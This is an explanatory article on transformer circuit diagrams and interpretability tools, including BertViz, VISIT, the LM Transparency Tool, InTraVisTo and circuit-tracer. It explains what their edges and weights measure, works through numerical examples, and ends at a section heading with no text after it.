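# Transformer circuit visualisation tools and what their diagrams show

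## What a circuit diagram of a transformer shows

A transformer circuit diagram shows part of the computation inside a language model. Its nodes represent parts of the model or intermediate results, and its edges represent what passes between them. Most people who make these diagrams work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms a neural network learned in training. They usually want to explain one behaviour at a time, such as why a model finishes a certain kind of sentence with a particular word. They use *circuit* to mean a small subgraph of the computation that they believe is responsible for the behaviour.

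A transformer's components all read from and add to a shared vector. The edges in a circuit diagram appear only when an analyst splits that vector into the components' separate contributions, so they don't represent direct connections the way lines in a wiring diagram do.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Much circuit research still uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 768 numbers, based on the token's identity and position. These vectors then go through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy transformed information from earlier token positions to the current one, followed by an MLP block, a feed-forward network (FFN in some papers) that works on one position at a time. A *component* is a whole attention head or a whole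 MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

No component overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from its current value and adds the result back in. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. With the layers numbered 0 to 11, the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $b$ is

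$$x_i^{(b)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{b-1}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{12}\mathrm{head}_{l,k}(i) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(i)\right)$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector the token started with. This is an identity, not an approximation.

Whatever a head in layer 0 adds is therefore still in the sum when layer 11 reads it, unless something in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, which frees space for later layers. A head in layer 11 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 0 directly, without involving the ten layers between them. If $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the matrix through which the early component writes and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ the matrix through which the late one reads, the product $W_{\mathrm{in}}W_{\mathrm{out}}$ acts as a set of "virtual weights" joining the two. This product can be close to zero, because each head writes into at most 64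 of the stream's 768 dimensions and a later head can easily read from different ones.

Trained models do seem to have such long connections. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every eligible pair of heads in GPT-2 small by how closely the directions one head writes to align with those the other reads from, and kept the connections that stood out even among pairs the same number of layers apart. These connections spanned a median of five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. Heads in layer 0 aligned strongly with heads in layers 10 and 11, but less than expected by chance with heads in layers 1 to 7. These results come from the weights alone, so they are evidence of which channels exist, not of how much a given prompt uses them.

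However, each component reads a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled by the spread of the stream's values. That spread depends on everything in the sum, so the contributions are not strictly separate when the component reads them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard workaround, which is to treat the scale as a constant. Normalisation then becomes a linear map plus a fixed offset, and the sum can again be split into separate contributions.

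### Inside an attention head

An attention head's computation has two parts, and a picture of attention weights shows only one of them. For a head at position $i$, with $j$ running over position $i$ and all earlier ones,

$$a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The left-hand formula is the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. The head computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each position it can attend to. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the length of the query, 64 in GPT-2 small) and converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The right-hand formula is the output-value part, which determines what the head copies. In GPT-2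 small, $W_V$ compresses each source vector from 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands it back to 768. The head applies the same two matrices to every token. If it puts weight 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, it adds nine tenths of the first token's transformed vector and one tenth of the second's.

Elhage and colleagues found that mistakes made by one-layer models illustrate the split. If a single head makes the model more likely to write "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's attention to "keep" depends on both "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at". What it copies depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whether the current word is "in" or "at".

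An earlier component can affect a head by changing its queries, its keys or its values (Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition). Changes to the queries or keys affect which positions the head attends to, while changes to the values affect what information it moves. A diagram that draws one plain line between two heads does not distinguish these three effects.

The same arithmetic lets a head serve several purposes. Its matrices are fixed, but the stream they multiply changes with the prompt, and 64 dimensions leave room for several unrelated kinds of matching and copying. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that tends to stand for one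 describable thing. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it hurt each task more than removing any other head in its layer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, a larger model, the median head's main operation accounts for under a quarter of its attention, even after excluding "sinks", the tokens that receive a head's unneeded attention. Heads also recur across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared a task about people's names with one about coloured objects and found 25 of 32 top heads in common. A single operation can also involve more than one head. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding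 the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about a quarter of the simple attention operations they extracted were spread over several heads. A label on a node therefore describes only what the component does in the task under study, and the component may do something else in another task.

### From a sum to a graph

A program that runs a transformer keeps only the running total of the components' outputs, called the residual stream. A diagram with a node for the stream after each step would explain very little, because every path would go through the same chain of nodes. Because the total is a sum, the analyst can delete the stream nodes and feed each component the separate outputs of everything before it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this the "residual rewrite". The model still computes exactly what it did before, but the graph now has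 an edge from every component to every later component that can read it, even if their layers aren't adjacent. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice matters because the graph's connectivity defines which interactions count as direct and which as indirect.

The graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. Its edges can be counted layer by layer. The sources for layer $b$ are the input and 13 components from each earlier layer, which makes $1+13b$ sources. Each source connects separately to the query, key and value of each of the layer's 12 heads, which makes 36 edges per source. The MLP block runs after the heads in its layer, so it receives edges from the same sources and from those 12 heads. The output receives edges from all $1 + 13 \times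 12 = 157$ other nodes.

| Layer | Earlier sources | Edges into heads | Edges into the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 13 |
| 1 | 14 | 504 | 26 |
| 2 | 27 | 972 | 39 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 144 | 5,184 | 156 |
| All 12 layers | 870 | 31,320 | 1,014 |

Adding the 157 edges into the output gives 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts this way and confirms the figure against the software. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* sorts the edges by type and gets the same total: 28,512 between two heads, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP block or the input, 78 among the MLP blocks and the input, and 157 into the output. It gives the number of nodes as 156, which leaves out the input and the output. A tool that reports a different number of edges has probably defined them differently. For example, merging query, key and value into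 one line reduces the count to 11,611.

The 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small is coarse, with one node per component regardless of prompt length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position. On short sentences about two people, the resulting graph has about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. Splitting the MLP blocks into single neurons increases the number further, and Wang counts about 630 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small.

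Nobody can read a drawing with 32,491 lines, so every readable diagram shows only a selection of the edges. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept 68 edges, about 0.2%, when they used it to explain how GPT-2 small picks a plausible end date for a war that began in 1517. The median circuit in Mahale's large set for another task had 200 edges, or 0.6%. Usually the software gives each edge a weight and leaves out those below a *threshold*. There are several methods for calculating the weights, and they do not always agree. Layout can also leave edges out. The opening figure of Conmy and colleagues' paper compares a circuit with the graph of the whole model but, as its caption notes, shows only the edges between adjacent layers. Of the 28,512 possible edges between heads, 4,752 join adjacent layers, or one in six.

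When a diagram shows no edge between two nodes, the edge may have scored just under the threshold, the analyst may have excluded that kind of edge from the start, or the connection may do nothing on these prompts. Only the last is a fact about the model, and readers can't tell from the diagram alone which one applies.

### A test case, and three ways to probe it

Much of the research on circuits uses the same test case, indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built it in *Interpretability in the Wild* from sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and scored the model by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small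 averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the probability goes to words that are neither name, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

The task is appealing partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. This doesn't show that the model follows anything like that rule. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how the model does the task.

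Nearly all the evidence for such a proposal comes from three operations. *Ablation* removes a component or an edge by replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. A fall in the logit difference suggests that the model relied on the missing part, but the difference can also fall because the replacement value is unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. When the prompts are almost identical, the result shows which parts of the model handle the difference between them.

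*Attribution* divides a result into shares credited to its inputs, without changing the computation. This is simple at the output because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' contributions. Multiplying one component's contribution by the unembedding matrix gives its direct share of every logit, as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed.

These operations can rank the same head very differently. A head whose only effect is to change where a later head attends has a direct share of roughly zero, but ablating it may make the model's answer wrong.

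Patching results also depend heavily on the second prompt, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with variants of the same task. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes only the right answer, from "Mary" to "John", so patching between the two versions finds the parts that track who the indirect object is and where that name appears. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" instead leaves no repeated name, so patching finds parts that depend on the repetition. Neither comparison would find a component that detects only that a name should come next, because that is true of all three prompts.

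## Choosing a tool by the question it answers

Users should decide what question they want to answer before choosing a tool that computes something relevant to it, because two tools can draw similar diagrams of the same prompt in which the lines represent different things. A thick line in one tool shows where a head attended strongly, while in another it shows where replacing a value changed the model's answer, and these are often different places.

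For questions about one prediction, such as why GPT-2 small ended a particular sentence with "Mary", several tools work on a single prompt. BertViz draws attention maps, which show how strongly each head attended to each token. VISIT draws the most active parts of the model and labels each with a word. The LM Transparency Tool and *InTraVisTo* (2025) draw the flow of information between token positions, layer by layer. circuit-tracer, which also runs in a browser on the Neuronpedia website, draws a graph of features.

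A graph of one sentence is a poor guide to a whole task, because the graph may depend on the names in that sentence. Like other methods that build component graphs by intervention, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm averages each edge's effect over many pairs of prompts. But someone has to write those pairs, and an average can hide two mechanisms that each handle half of the prompts.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a browser for questions about a single head. It shows the head's attention across a large collection of texts, which helps because many heads have more than one function.

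The choice also depends on whether the user is looking for a hypothesis or already has one. BertViz, VISIT and the token-flow tools record a normal run of the model, so they can suggest that a head matters but can't show what would have happened without it. In a component graph made by intervention, each edge is already the result of a small test. circuit-tracer computes its edges by attribution, but it also lets the user set a feature to a new value and see how the output changes, which Anthropic listed among the main uses when it announced the tool. Interventions usually take the most compute, so it makes sense to look for candidates first and test only those.

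In the table, a run is one pass of a prompt through the model, and TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and editing a model's activations.

| Kind of tool | Nodes | Edge weight | Contrasting prompt? | Cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map (BertViz) | Token positions, within one layer | Attention weight | No | One run; slow display for long prompts | Most models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site |
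| Word-labelled flow graph (VISIT) | Heads, neurons, intermediate vectors | Activation, attention weight or vector length | No | One run; GPT-2 medium needs no GPU | GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-Neo, Llama-2-7B |
| Token-position flow (LM Transparency Tool, InTraVisTo) | Token states at each layer | Estimated contribution to the next state | No | One run | For the LM Transparency Tool, those in TransformerLens |
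| Component graph by intervention | Heads and MLP blocks | Change in the output when the edge's value is replaced | Usually | From a few runs, with gradient estimates, to one or more per edge | Any whose activations the user can edit |
| Feature graph (circuit-tracer) | Features, input tokens, candidate next tokens | Direct linear effect | No | One run, then backward passes for up to 7,500 features by default; a 15 GB GPU can handle Gemma-2 2B | Those with trained dictionaries, including Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 20B |
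| Single-head browser (HeadVis) | Token positions | Attention weight, over many texts | No | A scan of a dataset in advance | 37 on Neuronpedia in June 2026 |

### Which tools still had maintainers in 2026

Several of these tools began as code for a single paper, and not all have kept up with newer models, but circuit-tracer has. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced in April that it had gained support for another type of trained dictionary. Neuronpedia also added feature graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. Anyone installing circuit-tracer should check which copy they have. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, Python's package index, shows that version 0.5.0 came from another account's fork, although the page cites the Decode Research repository.

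HeadVis is easier to use on Neuronpedia than to install. Anthropic's *headvis* repository is marked as unmaintained, and users have to complete the code that extracts attention from a model, preferably with an AI coding assistant. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced the Neuronpedia version in June. It covers more than 36,000 heads and includes a finder that ranks a model's heads by measures such as how often they continue a repeated sequence.

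BertViz did not change from August 2023 until at least April 2025, but Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* page lists an update in January 2026. VISIT and the LM Transparency Tool look dormant. Ecosyste.ms' *VISIT* page lists no releases and no changes for about two years, and the tool's instructions give Python 3.9.7 as the tested version. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool* page showed that the last change to the LM Transparency Tool was a year old. That tool's licence also rules out commercial use.

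### What BertViz shows

The three views in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) all show the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from the query-key part of a head.

The head view shows the prompt twice, in two columns. Lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger attention weights, and each head has its own colour. In "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 small head attends from each word to the word before it. Other heads pick out list items, verbs or the words that make up an acronym.

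Vig also used this view to look for gender bias. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse", while from "He" it attended more to "doctor". GPT-2's continuations also treated "She" as the nurse and "He" as the doctor. The head may therefore contribute to the biased continuations, but only an intervention such as ablating it could show whether it does.

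The model view shows every head's attention pattern at once in a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer. This makes it easier to search the many patterns a model produces. BERT-Large, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 patterns for each input. When the input is a pair of sentences, heads that connect the two stand out by their cross-hatched patterns.

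The neuron view shows how a head computes its attention weights. For a chosen token, it displays the query, the key of every token the head can attend to, the entry-by-entry product of query and key, the sum of those entries, and the final weight after the softmax. Vig applied it to head 1.10 of GPT-2 small, which in the head view had seemed to spread its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words. The neuron view showed that the weight fell off gradually with distance. A few entries of the product accounted for most of the decline. The queries were nearly identical for every word except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text's content. The neuron view needs queries and keys that the standard Hugging Face interface doesn't return, so it works only with the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with BertViz.

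The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length. GPT-2 small computes about 727,000 for 100 tokens and 72 million for 1,000. Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page, which reproduces the tool's documentation, advises users with long prompts to display only some of the layers. It also warns that attention weights don't necessarily explain a prediction.

### Why a large attention weight can mean little

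An attention map shows only the first factor of $a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, the vector a head adds for each token. Take a head that attends to two tokens, with vectors of two numbers instead of 768:

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | What the head adds | Length of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.027, 0.036) | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.1 | (4, −3) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 |

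BertViz would draw the line to the first token nine times as strong as the line to the second. But the second token contributes a vector eleven times as long as the first token's, and the head's output, (0.427, −0.264), points in almost exactly the same direction as the second token's vector.

Real models have this imbalance too. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) compared attention weights with the lengths of value vectors in GPT-2 and found that tokens with low attention can have much longer vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes using the length of the weighted vector instead, which in the notation used here is

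$$\lVert a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

This is the last column of the example, and it is a better default than the raw weight for finding out what a head copied. It still doesn't account for direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector has no effect if no later component reads the dimensions it occupies.

The weight on the first token in the example still affects the output, because a token with a near-zero value vector can act as a sink and keep the head's output small. If the first token were masked out, the second would get the full weight of 1 and the head would add (4, −3), ten times as much as before. Vig suggests that attention to the first token in GPT-2 is often "null attention" of this kind. A strong line to the first token is therefore usually a sign that the head has little to do at that position, rather than evidence that the first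 word matters to the answer.

Attention maps have another weakness, which measuring lengths doesn't fix. They label each position with its input token, but after the first layer the residual stream there also holds information from other tokens, so a reader can't always tell from the labels why a head attends to a position. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position.

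### VISIT: adding words to the graph

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) is meant to show what the vectors contain as well as where they go. It draws the computation at the last token position of one prompt, including the MLP blocks that attention maps leave out. It labels each node using the logit lens, which reads a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and finds its top-ranked token. A node's colour shows how highly it ranks a target token, normally the model's answer.

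VISIT draws only the lines with the highest scores, and higher scores get wider lines. The score is the vector's length where the model adds vectors, and the coefficient where it multiplies a vector by one. For a value vector, the coefficient is the attention weight, so the line from a value vector into its head ignores the vector's length and can mislead in the same way as a line in BertViz. The line from a head to the attention block's output does reflect length.

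Katz and Belinkov trace "Buenos Aires is the capital of" through layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The logit lens gives "Argentina" less than a 1% chance at the layer's input and about 63% at its output. The widest line in the attention part leads back to head 11, which is labelled "Argentina". Within that head, the value vector with the highest attention weight comes from the token "Aires", and its top four words include "Argentine" and "Argentina". In a few minutes, a user can form the specific hypothesis that head 8.11 retrieves the country from the city's name, and can then test it by ablating that head.

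A label's reliability depends on the kind of node. Katz and Belinkov took 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answers correctly, decoded pairs of vectors and counted how many of their top 50 tokens matched. Head outputs shared tokens with the model's later states only after multiplication by $W_O$. Only the few longest head outputs in each layer overlapped much with the attention block's total output, which supports ranking heads by length. Queries and keys showed almost no overlap with each other or with the value vectors, whichever way the researchers decoded them. VISIT still displays labels for queries and keys, but this result gives little reason to trust them.

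Katz and Belinkov also ran the "Mary and John" sentence from the indirect object task. In layer 10, the graph showed one head ranking "Mary" last of all tokens, which matches a head that Wang and colleagues had already found, by intervention, makes the correct name less likely. Labels in the same graph can easily mislead. The attention block's output in that layer decodes as "John", with "Mary" at about 2%, yet the stream after the addition gives "Mary" almost 93%. The logit lens rescales each vector before decoding it, so a label doesn't show a contribution's size relative to the stream it joins, and the percentages on separate nodes can't be added. Katz and Belinkov present the tool as a way to speed up this kind of research, not to replace interventions.

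Two of their findings also affect how to read other diagrams. The first is that the normalisation step before each component, which most diagrams leave out, changes which words a vector favours in GPT-2 medium. Before the step in layer 15, the top ten tokens included "the", "not" and "a". Afterwards, those three were gone and the list included words like "subsidiaries" and "Redmond". The change must come from the weights and offsets that the step learned in training, because the logit lens normalises every vector and would give the same result for a rescaled copy. An edge calculation that only divides by the scale would therefore miss it. Katz and Belinkov interpret the step as a filter that removes common function words, but all the evidence comes from short factual prompts, and they didn't test whether the filtering affects the model's answers.

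The other finding is that some neurons are nearly always active. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, at least one of the 4,096 MLP neurons was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, but their effect is spread over many tokens, so they probably do little to raise one answer above another. Katz and Belinkov think they act as a roughly constant addition to the residual stream. A tool that keeps the most active neurons will include them in almost every graph, where they look as important as neurons that respond to the prompt. Drawing the graph again for an unrelated prompt is a quick way to spot them, because they will appear in both.

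## Drawing the flow between token positions

VISIT draws the computation at one token position, so its graphs stop at the vectors an attention head reads from other tokens. The LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo draw every position. Both stack the layers from bottom to top, with nodes for the residual stream at each token, and their lines show how much the lower nodes contribute to each node above them.

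Since every node is a sum of vectors, both tools have to divide the credit for that sum among its terms. They use different formulas, so a component can appear in one tool's diagram but not the other's.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, introduced the method behind the LM Transparency Tool. Their graph has two nodes per layer at each position, one for the stream after the attention heads have added their outputs and one for the stream after the MLP block has added its own. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small produces 350 nodes, including the 14 starting vectors. The algorithm picks out the important ones by working down from the prediction:

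1. Start with the stream at the last position, after the last layer.
2. Score every line that enters this node from the step below.
3. Keep the lines that score above a threshold τ, along with the nodes at their lower ends.
4. Do the same for each of those nodes, and continue down to the input tokens.

Scoring a line requires splitting the node into its terms. After an MLP block there are only two, the stream that entered the block and the block's output. After the attention heads there are many more, because Ferrando and Voita split each head's output by source token. The vector that head $h$ carries from position $j$ to position $i$ is

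$$z^h_{ij} = a^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, L\, x_j$$

where $L$ is the normalisation step with its scale frozen. At the last position of the example sentence, 12 heads reading from 14 tokens give 168 vectors, and the stream itself makes 169. $L$ includes the weights that the normalisation step learned in training but not its offset. Leaving out the offset does little harm, because a head's attention weights add up to 1 and the offset therefore contributes the same vector wherever the head attends.

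If the node is $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the score of each term is

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_k, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}{\sum_n \mathrm{proximity}(z_n, y)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's entries, ignoring their signs. The formula is easier to understand one entry at a time. An entry of $z_k$ with the same sign as the matching entry of $y$ earns credit equal to its size, and loses some if it overshoots. An entry with the opposite sign costs as much as it would have earned. A vector therefore scores well if it is long and points roughly the same way as the total. If the costs exceed the credits, the formula sets the proximity to zero. The division then makes the importances of all the terms add up to 1.

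The tool draws one line for each pair of positions, so it adds up the scores of all the heads that connect them. The line from a position to itself also includes the residual stream that was already there. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita dropped the single-head vectors that scored below τ before adding up the rest. In principle, this can hide a connection that many heads share. Ten heads that each carry 0.02 from the same token would all disappear at a threshold of 0.03, although together they carry 0.2. However, Ferrando and Voita saw no significant difference when they dropped the weak vectors first.

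MLP blocks generally score higher than heads, partly because an MLP block's output is scored against one other vector, while a head's vector is scored against 168 in the example. A single threshold for both therefore favours the MLP blocks. Ferrando and Voita suggest that users could set separate thresholds, but they did not try this. They used a threshold of 0.04 to draw the "Mary" sentence in GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 2-7B. Moving the slider between such values can produce a very different picture.

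The scores are also local, since each is a share of the sum that the line enters, not of the final prediction. If three lines in a row each score 0.05, all three survive a threshold of 0.04, even though the token at the bottom accounts for 5% of 5% of 5% of the node at the top, or about one part in 8,000. The scoring formula comes from an earlier method called ALTI, which carries contributions through the whole model, but Ferrando and Voita kept only the step between neighbouring nodes. The first token on a long unbroken path in one of their drawings may therefore have contributed very little, even though each step was above the threshold.

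### Using the LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for exploring these routes. Circles show the stream after each block, green lines show attention between positions, and purple squares show MLP blocks. The user chooses which token to explain by clicking the triangle above it, and can change the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser.

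Clicking a green line shows which head is most responsible for it. For that head, the tool displays an attention map, like the ones in BertViz, and a contribution map. The weights in the attention map add up to 1 for each token, while the contributions add up to the head's importance at that step. A head that attends strongly to a sink but copies almost nothing from it has a dark cell in the attention map and a nearly empty contribution map, so comparing the two is a quick way to avoid mistaking strong attention for a large contribution.

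Clicking a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most to the update. VISIT instead lists the neurons with the highest activations, but a highly active neuron can contribute little if its output vector is short. Clicking a circle applies the logit lens to the stream at that point and shows which words the last block promoted or suppressed. The user can then list the words that a single head or neuron promoted or suppressed.

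The tool comes with GPT-2, OPT (a family of models from Meta) and Llama 2. For any other model that TransformerLens supports, the user adds its name to a settings file. Models that TransformerLens doesn't support need new code to connect them to the tool. Tufanov and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters. The tool runs on one machine, so models that need several may not work.

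### InTraVisTo's Sankey diagram

InTraVisTo draws a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band represents the amount of flow. Green nodes are attention, pink nodes are MLP blocks and blue nodes are the points where their outputs join the residual stream. Each node's labels show the most likely tokens decoded from its vector and the most likely tokens decoded from what the node changed. A drawing of a 32-layer model would be very tall, so the example in *InTraVisTo* shows only the top five layers.

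Let $x$ be the stream that enters a layer, $u$ the attention update and $m$ the MLP update, so that the stream becomes $x' = x + u$ and then $x'' = x' + m$. The tool calculates each update's share from ordinary vector lengths:

$$s_u = \frac{\lVert u\rVert_2}{\lVert u\rVert_2 + \lVert x\rVert_2}, \qquad s_m = \frac{\lVert m\rVert_2}{\lVert m\rVert_2 + \lVert x'\rVert_2}$$

It then works backwards from the top of the model. If $F$ is the flow through a node, the three steps inside a layer are

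$$F_{\mathrm{MLP}} = s_m F_{x''}, \qquad F_{x'} = F_{x''}, \qquad F_{\mathrm{att}} = s_u F_{x'}$$

and the flow that reaches position $j$ at the bottom of the layer is

$$F_{x,j} = (1 - s_{u,j})\,F_{x',j} + \sum_{i \ge j} \bar a_{ij}\,F_{\mathrm{att},i}$$

Here $\bar a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over the heads in the layer. The first term is what stays in the stream at position $j$. The second combines what position $j$ supplied to itself and to later positions through attention.

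The equations conserve flow. The step $F_{x'} = F_{x''}$ is correct even though the MLP block takes a share, because the block's input is $x'$ and its share therefore also comes from $x'$. If the diagram draws that share as a detour that leaves the stream at $x'$ and rejoins it at $x''$, the two bands leaving $x'$ carry $s_m$ and $1 - s_m$ of the flow, which add up to all of it. If it drew the MLP block as a separate source, the total would be more than 1. The attention step also keeps the total constant, since the averaged weights from each position add up to 1. If users display only the largest attention contributions, the remaining bands no longer add up to the full flow unless the software rescales them.

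Because flow is conserved, all of it ends up at the input tokens, including the part that went through MLP blocks. When a model answers a question about the capital of Italy, the diagram traces "Rome" back to words in the prompt. None of those words contains the answer, so the model must have stored it in its weights, but the diagram has no node for stored knowledge. Information flow routes have the same limitation, because the MLP line and the line that bypasses the block start at the same lower node.

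InTraVisTo's flow is cumulative, unlike the scores in information flow routes. A band at the bottom shows what is left after every division above it, so three successive shares of 5% produce a band too thin to see. The widths are therefore easier to interpret as shares of the final vector, but any error in the shares compounds from one layer to the next.

The averaging over heads is a more serious weakness. It weights every head equally, however little the head writes, and uses the raw attention weight. In the earlier attention-weight example, the head added (0.027, 0.036) from a first token with weight 0.9 and (0.4, −0.3) from a second with weight 0.1. Suppose this is the only head in the layer, both tokens come before the current position, and the stream at that position is (2, −1). InTraVisTo assigns 17% of the flow to the first token and 2% to the second. Information flow routes assign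 none to the first and 19% to the second. The second token supplied nearly all of the update, so the routes are much more accurate here. InTraVisTo can hide the start token, which is a common sink, but this doesn't help when the sink is another token.

The tool can also divide the flow by decoding the vectors into token probabilities and giving more weight to branches whose probabilities are similar. This brings the calculation closer to words the model might output. But it depends on the logit lens, and two vectors can decode to the same likely tokens even if one is much too short to affect the sum.

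### One layer, drawn both ways

The two formulas can give nearly the same result for one update and opposite results for the next. In this example layer, the stream starts as (3, 1), attention adds (1, 2) and the MLP block adds (0, −1). For simplicity, one head reads from one token, so the attention update has a single part.

| Term | Sum it enters | Proximity | Importance in the routes | Share in InTraVisTo |
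|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, (3, 1) | (4, 3) | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Attention update, (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Stream, (4, 3) | (4, 2) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| MLP update, (0, −1) | (4, 2) | 6 − 7 = −1, set to 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

For the attention update, the total (4, 3) has an $\ell_1$ length of 7. The update is at an $\ell_1$ distance of 4 from the total and the old stream is at a distance of 3, so their proximities are 7 − 4 = 3 and 7 − 3 = 4. The update's share is therefore 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.43. InTraVisTo instead uses the Euclidean lengths of the update and the old stream, √5 and √10, which give the update a share of 2.24 / (2.24 + 3.16) = 0.41, so the two tools would draw almost the same line.

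The MLP update reduces the second coordinate, so it points against the total, and information flow routes assign it zero importance. Lowering the threshold never restores its edge. InTraVisTo uses only the update's length, which is 1 compared with the stream's 5, and draws a band with a sixth of the flow.

The routes leave out that update, although it could decide the prediction. Suppose the two candidates for the next token are A, whose logit is the first coordinate, and B, whose logit is 1.5 times the second. Before the MLP update, A's logit is 4 and B's is 4.5. Afterwards, A's is 4 and B's is 3, so the update changes the model's output from B to A. The final normalisation divides both coordinates by a common scale, which would not change the order.

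InTraVisTo includes the MLP update regardless of its effect. An update of (0, 1) would have the same length and get the same band, but it would have increased B's lead instead of ending it.

The importances in the routes also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating every vector in the table by 45 degrees reduces the attention update's importance from 3/7 to 1/3, because the rotation changes the lengths found by adding up entries. InTraVisTo's shares stay the same because they use ordinary length, which rotation doesn't change. Someone could rotate the whole stream in a model like Llama 2 and adjust the matrices to match without changing its predictions, because normalisation only rescales the vector once the next matrices have absorbed its learned weights. Small differences between importances are therefore poor evidence that one component matters more than another.

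### How the routes compare with patching

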